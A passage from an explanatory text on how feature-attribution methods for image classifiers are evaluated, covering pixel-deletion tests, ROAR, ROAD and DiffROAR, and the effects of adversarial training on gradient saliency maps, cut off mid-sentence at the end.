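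The attribution method RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times. It scores each pixel by the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME had scores of 0.122 and 0.694. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat-map by weighting the network's internal feature maps with gradients, had 0.123 and 0.677.

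Later papers found that the two scores favor different kinds of heat-map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, because they restore secondary evidence early. It prefers deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original. Its own method leads on deletion, while RISE leads on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) prefers deletion for a similar reason, and RISE again comes first on insertion. The argument about closeness is reasonable, but a paper that reports only deletion leaves the lower part of the ranking largely untested.

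### Which method is best for the next image

Comparisons of attribution methods usually report averages over many images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked whether the tests also rank the methods consistently from one image to the next. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and ran the tests on all 10,000 test images. They compared four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. They deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, by replacing them with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

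For each image, the test puts the methods in order from best to worst. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement between these orders with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between judges:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same order and 0 if the orders agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for deletion from the top with the average colour. The edge detector raised that figure because it ranked low so consistently. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 with the average colour and 0.13 with random colours. For deletion from the bottom, alpha never exceeded 0.28.

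With 10,000 images, the average scores were precise enough to show with confidence which method did best on average. But the low alphas mean that this ranking of methods is a poor guide to which will do best on a new image. A doctor judging one scan therefore learns little from a method's average score about how well it works on that scan. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task. Their results show only that these tests can be unreliable.

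The average results also depended on the order of deletion. When pixels were deleted from the top of the ranking, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. When pixels were deleted from the bottom, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour leaves the edge visible, but with a different contrast. An edge-like map therefore does well when pixels are deleted from the bottom of the ranking and badly when they are deleted from the top, even if it reflects nothing about the network.

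The other explanation is that Tomsett and colleagues sorted pixels by signed score. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so the test from the bottom deleted these pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but for 59% of the images the probability was already above 0.99 and had almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less. Bach and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting with the scores closest to zero, which amounts to sorting by absolute value.

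Some images also lose their class easily whichever pixels are deleted first. Maps of frogs generally scored better than maps of other classes when pixels were deleted from the top of the ranking, and worse when they were deleted from the bottom. For SHAP, the correlation between the two AOPC values across images was 0.77, so images with a good result from the top tended to have a bad one from the bottom. Each test therefore partly measures how easily an image loses its class, not just how good its ranking is.

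### What takes the place of a deleted pixel

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another. After a few hundred replacements, the picture is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the picture has lost evidence for the class or because the network responds unpredictably to such pictures, and we can't separate the two causes from the curve alone.

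In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that masking random pixels in ImageNet photographs lowered the class score faster at first than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. They point to the pattern of damage as the reason, although the test, taken literally, would mean that random numbers explain the network better than Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid block, while random pixels are scattered across the image, and the other methods that scored well also marked scattered pixels.

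To check this, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half the chosen pixels were masked, and it disappeared once all of them were, because both orders had then removed the same pixels. Wang and Wang admit that they could not vary the scattering without also changing which pixels were masked. Still, the result suggests that both the location of the pixels and their scattering matter. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so they have an unfair advantage in tests that delete single pixels. Deleting fixed patches, as Samek and colleagues did, should reduce it.

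Replacing pixels with something less conspicuous makes the picture look less strange but may not remove much information. Samek and colleagues compared four replacements on photographs of scenes. After they blurred the important patches or filled them with an average colour, the network could still recognise the scene. Two kinds of random colour separated the top of the ranking from the bottom much better. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that blurring small regions barely affects a good classifier, because it can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, however, they were concerned that restoring an oval group of pixels on a plain background can produce a picture that the network classifies as a balloon. A blurred background makes this kind of error less likely.

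How strange a picture is to a network also depends on the network's training. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two networks with the same architecture. The standard network soon stopped predicting the correct class as plain patches covered more of the image. The other had been trained on data that included heavily altered images, and it still classified mostly covered pictures correctly. Retraining the classifier on masked images also makes them more familiar, but it changes the model being tested.

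### Forty ways to delete a patch

Blücher and colleagues then measured how much these choices affect the comparison of attribution methods. They filled deleted patches with the average colour of the dataset, a piece of another photograph, a colour from the same image, the output of a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, or a realistic filling generated by a diffusion model. These five fillings, combined with four patch sizes and the two networks, gave 40 versions of the test. They used each version to rank several gradient-based methods, LRP and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

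Deleting pixels from the top of the ranking produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and deleting them from the bottom produced 23. When pixels from other photographs replaced the deleted ones, the test from the top ranked Integrated Gradients first, LRP second and the gradient third, while the test from the bottom ranked LRP first, the gradient second and Integrated Gradients third. When a diffusion model filled in the deleted pixels instead, each test gave the order that the other had given with the photographs.

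Let r be the area under the prediction curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, when patches are deleted in random order. A harsh filling, such as pieces of other photographs, destroys the prediction quickly and makes r small, say 0.2. A perfect ranking could then lower the area to 0 when patches are deleted from the top, which beats random by only 0.2, and raise it to 1 when they are deleted from the bottom, which beats random by 0.8. The test from the top therefore has little room to separate good methods from bad ones. With a gentle filling, such as the diffusion model's, r is large and the test from the bottom has little room instead.

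The results fit this account. As r increased, the methods differed more in the test from the top (a correlation of 0.88) and less in the test from the bottom (−0.92). In the comparison above, the methods have the most room to differ when pixels are deleted from the bottom with the harsh filling or from the top with the gentle filling. LRP came first in both of these tests, the gradient second and Integrated Gradients third.

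Blücher and colleagues therefore take the area under the curve for deleting from the bottom and subtract the area under the curve for deleting from the top. They call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. The random curve cancels out, so a random ranking scores 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1, whatever filling replaces the deleted pixels. This is essentially the area between the curves that Samek and colleagues had proposed, which Blücher and colleagues say later work did not take up. With this measure, the 40 versions produced 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

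In the final comparison, with 25 patches per image, Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, a form of occlusion 0.33 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Gradient times input scored 0.05 with signed scores and 0.19 with absolute ones, a larger difference than many of those between methods.

Agreement among 40 versions of a test doesn't prove that the winning method is right, since they could all share a bias. A combined score can also hide a failure at one end of the ranking. In the table for f, the order b, a, d, c still has a positive difference, although it puts c last. Because the ranking assumption covers both ends, researchers should report the two areas separately as well as the difference.

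### Tuning the test and training for it

If the settings determine which method scores best, a researcher can choose settings that favour her own method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows this with MNIST digits and a deletion score where lower is better.

| Method | Deleted pixels filled with random noise | Deleted pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
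| Gradient size | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP comes last when the deleted pixels are replaced with noise and first when they are blurred. Both fillings are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either choice. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat finding a favourable setting as an optimisation problem, searching the settings that researchers would normally accept for the one that most improves the chosen method's score relative to the others. As a partial defence, they propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

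Besides the filling, researchers can choose how many pixels to delete and what to record. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that many studies delete every pixel, but others stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the image. Wang and Wang recommend recording the class score rather than accuracy, because a pixel that contributes most to the correct class may contribute just as much to a rival class, so deleting it may not change the model's answer.

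A method can also score better because it alters images the same way the test does. RISE darkens parts of the image to compute its attributions, and its deletion test also darkens pixels. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage for Shapley values. When the test filled patches by extending the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with the same filling and 0.40 if computed with the average colour. Matching the test raised the score by 0.07, but Shapley values computed with the average colour still beat LRP, so matching doesn't explain their whole lead over LRP.

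*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* goes further by adding versions of the insertion and deletion scores to the classifier's training, so that the model learns to give predictions whose explanations score well. A good score after such training can still be accurate, since deleting the top pixels does lower this model's output. It may even mean more than usual, because the model was trained on masked images, a condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for calling an attribution faithful.

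But the score is no longer independent evidence that the ranking is good. Suppose deletion uses grey and insertion uses blur. A network could learn to stop predicting the class whenever any grey appears, and to recognise blurred pictures almost as well as sharp ones. Its deletion score would fall and its insertion score would rise, even if the ranking were no better than before. Scoring a random ranking on the same network would detect this, because the random ranking's scores would improve too. Testing with a filling not used in training would show whether the gain extends beyond grey and blur.

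## Removing top-ranked pixels and retraining on ImageNet

Removing pixels can lower a classifier's accuracy because information is lost or because the altered images look unlike its training images. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training a new classifier on the altered images, a test they called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Every training image now contains grey pixels, so any loss of accuracy should come from missing information. Under ROAR, a pixel is important if a newly trained network, rather than the original one, predicts the class less well without it.

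### The procedure and its cost

The researcher uses a trained network and an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top 10% in each image with the dataset's average colour. She trains a new network, from random starting weights, on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. She repeats this with the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced, always using the original network's rankings. A better ranking should make the new networks' accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced.

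The controls rank pixels randomly or with a Sobel filter, which detects edges. Neither control uses the model, so an attribution method that doesn't outperform them gains nothing from using the model.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, and on two smaller collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They evaluated 18 estimators of importance at five levels of removal. They also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The two tests together produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, about 2,700 in all.

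### A check with 16 inputs

Before using photographs, they tried the test on invented data with a known answer. Each example has 16 columns, of which four contain information about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0

Here z is the hidden signal, η is a disturbance shared by all the columns, and ε is separate noise for each column. The lists a and d each hold 16 fixed numbers, and only the first four in a are nonzero. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then deleted columns in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones.

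Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the columns were gone and the removals reached the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that only the test with retraining can detect a bad ranking.

The early fall does reflect the original model's dependence on the 12 columns, so a deletion test correctly counts them as important to that model. They contain η without z, so the model can use them to subtract η from the other four, and deleting them leaves η in the prediction. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel η by combining the four informative columns. The worst order therefore misrepresents where the information is in the data, but not what the first model used.

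### What happened on photographs

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a new network can infer much of a photograph from a scattered tenth of its pixels.

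The three basic estimators were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values each time the signal passes back through a ReLU unit. Three further methods can be combined with any of these, and each uses the basic estimator to score 15 copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's 15 scores, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

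Suppose a pixel scores +3 in one noisy copy of an image and −3 in another. SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. If both scores are 2, SmoothGrad gives it 2, SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 4 and VarGrad gives it 0. The average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly agree whenever the average is close to zero. Hooker and colleagues report that the average seems to be close to zero for many images.

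The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in per cent. A good ranking should have a low figure in the middle column and a high figure in the right column.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
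| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than removing random pixels. Plain SmoothGrad made the rankings from gradients and Integrated Gradients worse and took 15 times as much computation. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad reduced accuracy far more than random removal on all three datasets. Whole objects had disappeared from the altered images, which may explain the larger drop.

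Hooker and colleagues thought keep-and-retrain distinguished methods poorly, because most of its results are close together. Its results on ImageNet also disagree with those of the removal test. The basic methods beat a random ranking, while VarGrad, which did best in the removal test, scores ten points below random. VarGrad probably keeps a compact piece of the object, whereas the other rankings keep pixels scattered across the image, from which a new network can infer the rest. Finding the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most is a different task from finding a small set that is enough on its own, as it was for the function f.

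### The new network can use what the old one ignored

Although the attribution explains the original network and not the retrained one, Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after inputs are removed, those inputs very probably informed the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the inputs did not inform the model or the remaining inputs contain the same information.

That last possibility can give a faithful ranking a low score. In the loan example, removing deposits would reduce a retrained model's accuracy only slightly, because it could instead use the stated salary, which the original model ignored. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue more generally that ROAR tests whether a ranking finds everything useful for the task, even though the trained model may not have used all of it.

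A large drop in accuracy is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the ranking found pixels with information about the class. It doesn't show that the ranking is faithful to the classifier, since a program that outlined the main object in each photograph without using the classifier might do as well as VarGrad.

Hooker and colleagues also advise against using ROAR on models that ignore some inputs, such as decision stumps, unless the researcher recomputes the ranking after every round of retraining. With such a model, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. They argue that deep networks don't have this problem because all inputs can contribute. But a trained network still may not use every input, so the loan example applies in a milder form.

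ROAR addresses redundancy by removing inputs at several levels and checking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy is removed. This can reveal that a redundant group exists, but it can't rank the group's members. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two images, one from each of two classes, that differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. A retrained classifier can tell the images apart using either of the first two pixels, so its accuracy falls only when both are removed. ROAR therefore gives the same result whichever of the two a method ranks first.

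In a large dataset, the groups differ from image to image, and accuracy falls more gradually than in this example. Park and colleagues propose shifting each image slightly in the direction opposite to its full list of scores, then using a diffusion model to make the result realistic again. Cai and colleagues object that a generative model gives the researcher less control over what changes in the image.

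### The shape of the removed area

Unlike a fixed classifier, a retrained network can also learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the network must detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so the test replaces them with grey. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey area to classify every picture correctly. Because accuracy stays at 100%, a perfect ranking appears worthless.

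They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels the test replaced) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate the new network can be. The test is meant to measure I(x′; C | M), the part that comes from the surviving pixel values. I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask alone, and I(M; C | x′) is what the mask could add once the altered image is known. If the filling is one flat colour, the mask can be recovered from the image, so I(M; C | x′) is zero and all the information in the mask about the class counts towards accuracy. In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the mask supplies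 one bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

To test how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. Its accuracy approached 80% with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Another small network learned to identify the flat-coloured pixels with almost no errors, which confirms that the mask can be recovered from the altered images.

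Their remedy replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. Finally, it adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to spot exact averages.

The tests agreed much better with this interpolated filling. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the top-ranked pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the bottom-ranked pixels first. When they used a flat colour and retrained, the correlation between the two rankings of the methods was −0.01. With the interpolated filling, it was 0.61. Skipping the retraining also hardly changed the rankings of the methods. The correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when removing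 from the top and 0.94 when removing from the bottom. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolating an isolated pixel from its neighbours mostly restores it. Removing scattered pixels this way removes little information, even if the network relied on them. ROAD therefore probably gives better scores to rankings that mark solid areas.

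An attribution's choice of pixels can also reveal information about the class, whatever the test does with those pixels. For example, a method could examine the whole image and then highlight the top left corner for a cat and the top right for a dog. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call such explanations "encoding" and prove that ROAR does not rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. The same holds for EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a model trained on randomly masked inputs. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports that ordinary attribution methods do something similar on small logical tasks, most consistently when the answer depends on combinations of inputs.

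### How much of the original result survives

With a flat filling, a mask can only add to the information available to a retrained network. This leakage makes a ranking look worse in ROAR than it is. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, so the random control isn't affected. The comparison was therefore unfair to gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and their failure to beat random is weak evidence that they rank uninformative pixels first.

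The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell to about 11% and 10% despite any information their masks revealed. Their lead over the other methods is less certain, because the other methods' masks may have revealed more and so kept their accuracy higher.

On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues obtained a different order. They compared Integrated Gradients with its three noisy variants, removing up to half of each image. When they removed the top-ranked pixels first and used a flat filling, plain Integrated Gradients came first, followed by VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad. With the interpolated filling, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad came last. Leakage can explain SmoothGrad's rise, since its masks revealed the most. But plain Integrated Gradients beat the ImageNet winners even with the flat filling,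 so the dataset or some other setting must also affect the order. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and small images, so we can't infer from its 80% figure how much the masks revealed on ImageNet.

Cai and colleagues mostly blame negative scores. For the basic methods, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores. These pixels often lie on the object because they count as evidence for a similar class. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the pixels left from a handwritten 7 form a 1. If the same pixels would be removed from a real 1, where they score positively, the retrained network can use their presence to identify the image as a 7.

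Hooker and colleagues' supplement supports part of this account. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the methods did slightly better than random. So the signs can explain why these methods had done worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat them by about 50 points. Cai and colleagues complain that comparing those two, which never give negative scores, with signed methods exaggerated how well ROAR separates good methods from bad.

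Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random result on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of small photographs. They prefer keep-and-retrain. With 10% of the pixels kept on STL-10, networks reached 71.99% accuracy with Integrated Gradients, 60.42% with the gradient and 60.19% with random pixels. Leakage may inflate these results too. On MNIST, the top 10% by Integrated Gradients gave 98.99% and the bottom 10% gave 97.02%, while random pixels gave 78.62%. If the ranking separated useful pixels from useless ones, the bottom 10% shouldn't beat random pixels. Informative negative scores or masks that trace the digit could cause this.

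They also suggest retraining only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time. This is about 100 times faster, and because the rest of the original network is unchanged, it partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model. The results still vary by dataset and network. When they removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute scores, Integrated Gradients beat random removal on MNIST and STL-10 but not on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 19.65%, against 19.12% for random removal. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well with ResNet-50 but was hardly better than random with SwinT, a transformer.

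Researchers still use the original test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% when half the pixels were removed using its method, lower than with any rival method. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the strangeness of altered images. This fairly describes its advantage over deletion without retraining, but it leaves out the information contained in the masks.

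### Training with randomly deleted patches

If the researcher deletes patches at random during training, their positions can't reveal the class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) used this idea in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* to build a test called the in-domain single-deletion score. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training an existing network on ImageNet, with one random patch blanked out in half the images. They leave the other half whole so that the network is trained on complete images too. They then use the same network to test every attribution method.

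For each test image, they delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the network's raw score for the correct class falls. They also add up the attribution scores within each patch. Their metric is the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, averaged over all images. It is 1 if the orders always match and around 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike ROAR, this metric covers the whole ranking, including the bottom.

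The extra training takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and changes the network only a little. Accuracy on whole images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most deleted, the original network reached 41.94% accuracy and the adjusted one 53.97%. The two networks' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a network of another design.

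Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods. Among those that work with any network, a version of Integrated Gradients did best on ResNet-50, with a score of only 0.25. Adding SmoothGrad made methods worse, as it mostly had in ROAR. But signed scores did better than absolute ones for the better methods, the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues had found. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a score's sign matters more when little of the image is deleted, and its size matters more when most of the image is gone. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797 with its own attributions. It classifies an image from small regions, which limits how much its patches can interact.

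The test uses the effect of deleting one patch as the right answer, so some of the low scores don't reflect bad attributions. On the function f, with each input as a patch, occlusion would score 1, Shapley values 0.33 and the input gradient −1. Shapley values score below 1 only because they split the product bc between its two inputs. If two patches hold the same evidence, a method scores higher for ranking both near the bottom.

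A method that makes the same deletions as the test can reproduce the test's target values exactly. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) compares methods on this score for three networks, and found no difference between its stored single-deletion effects and the test's target values. Hesse and colleagues accept the restriction to single patches because, they argue, any explanation has to simplify the model and no one level of simplicity is correct.

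## Testing whether large input gradients mark the pixels that matter

Shah and colleagues designed an experiment that could refute the ranking assumption for input gradients. They compute the gradient of the predicted class's raw score and rank the image's coordinates (each colour value of each pixel) by the gradient's absolute value there. In their main test, as in ROAR, a coordinate matters if a newly trained network can use it to predict the class.

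### Accuracy from the top and from the bottom

The test starts from predictive power, the best accuracy that a network of a given design could reach if it saw only some of each image's coordinates, with zeros in place of the rest. Shah and colleagues estimate it by training a new network on images altered in this way. They then define

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k kept − accuracy with only the bottom k kept

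where k is a percentage of the coordinates. A positive value means that the top of the ranking holds more information about the class than the bottom does. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative value contradicts the assumption, because the coordinates with large gradients then predict the class less well than those with small ones.

Photographs are so redundant that the accuracies from keeping only the top-ranked pixels and only the bottom-ranked pixels don't mean much unless they are compared. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results, keeping the tenth of pixels ranked highest by the gradient gave an accuracy less than one percentage point higher than keeping the tenth ranked lowest. The difference was about 2 points for Integrated Gradients and 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared.

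### Ordinary and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network answer wrongly. Adversarial training teaches the network to withstand such changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

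Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer), and δ is a change to the image x, whose correct class is y. The inner step searches for the change that most increases the loss while staying within a size limit ε, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient of the loss. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. The limit can apply to the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞) or to the overall distance from the original image (ℓ2). Networks trained this way are called robust.

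The experiments used four image datasets and values of k from 5% upwards, with five runs each. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST has pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Images | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and larger |
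| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | Near random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

A larger budget ε raised DiffROAR on all four datasets. For one robust SVHN network, the top 5% of coordinates gave roughly 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. Ordinary networks did not always fail, and SVHN was an exception. With three other network designs and k at 20%, ordinary training gave DiffROAR scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

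In DiffROAR, as in ROAR, a new network could learn the class from the positions of the blanked pixels. The top-k and bottom-k masks may reveal different amounts about the class, which could raise or lower the measured difference. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but a network can probably learn to recognise noise too. Their check without retraining is more helpful, because a fixed network can't learn from the masks. It gave the same contrast between ordinary and robust ResNets, though for the smaller networks both kinds of training gave positive values. The two versions of the test have different weaknesses, so their agreement on ResNets is some evidence for the contrast.

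Shah and colleagues' test also assumes that the retrained network uses the same features as the original, which they consider the test's main limitation. To avoid relying on this assumption, they made images for which they knew which pixels mattered.

### A digit in one half of the image and a pattern in the other

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of straight and slanted lines for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

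Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy on new ones, and blanking the patterned block almost never changed their predictions. The digit is therefore the part that matters, both for predicting the class and when tested by removal. Yet the large gradients covered both blocks in ordinary networks and only the digit in robust networks.

Shah and colleagues explained this by feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places that are informative only in other images. (This is separate from the leakage of class information through masks.) To test the explanation, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit in the top block and the pattern in the bottom block. The gradients of ordinary networks now marked only the digit. On images with the digit at the bottom, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The networks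 had learned to use only the top half, so the bottom half had no informative places that could leak into the gradients of other images.

The contrast also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. Shah and colleagues ruled out one rival explanation, that the stray gradients were left over from the network's random starting weights. After training, the gradients were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with their earlier values.

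Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion also marked the pattern when the digit could be in either block. On some images, LRP marked only the pattern. For these five methods, the only evidence is heat-maps that readers must judge by eye, whereas for plain gradients Shah and colleagues also counted how many top-ranked pixels fell in the patterned block. The occlusion result is surprising because blanking the whole pattern rarely changes the prediction. Covering a small part of it may shift the class score without changing the predicted class.

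### Five equal slopes for one signal

To prove that leakage can follow from ordinary training, Shah and colleagues simplified the images further. In the smallest version, an input has ten coordinates and the class y is +1 or −1. One of the first five coordinates, chosen at random, equals y, and the other nine are zero. The input

x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

belongs to class +1, and a good ranking for it would put the third coordinate first.

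The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. An earlier result, by Chizat and Bach, implies that if ordinary training of such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that makes the lowest score for a correct answer as high as possible for a given overall size of the weights. Shah and colleagues construct a max-margin classifier for this data. Apart from a scale factor, it computes

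f(x) = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

which equals 2s whenever s is between −1 and 1. The sign of s gives the right class every time, so the classifier has no need to keep track of which coordinate carried the signal. And because f depends only on the sum, its slope is the same in all five coordinates. It is zero in the other five. The gradient correctly separates places that can carry the signal from places that never do, but it can't identify the one that carries it in this input.

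The full theorem also covers blocks of several coordinates and a small amount of noise. It shows only that such a classifier exists, so a trained network may not resemble it. However, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-coordinate data, also gave equal weight to the five coordinates.

Occlusion ranks the coordinates correctly in this example, because setting the third coordinate to zero lowers f from 2 to 0, while setting any other to zero changes nothing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline also rank them correctly, because the empty coordinates already equal their baseline. In BlockMNIST, the block without the digit contains lines, so most of these methods can give nonzero scores to pixels there.

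In this example, leakage weakens the ranking without reversing it. Suppose we keep only the top-ranked coordinate. Five coordinates tie for first place, so an arbitrary choice among them picks the one with the signal in a fifth of the inputs. A new network has to guess on the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. Keeping only the bottom-ranked coordinate gives 50%, so DiffROAR is +10 points, compared with +50 for a perfect ranking. This kind of leakage therefore can't by itself explain the negative values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The strongest evidence in an image may have already saturated the output, as the fifth late payment did in the loan model, and so have a small slope. Alternatively, the new networks may have been able to infer the class from the masks.

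Adversarial training rules out the sum as a solution once ε is large enough. An attacker who can lower every coordinate by 0.35 reduces s from 1 to −0.75, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads instead to a function proportional to

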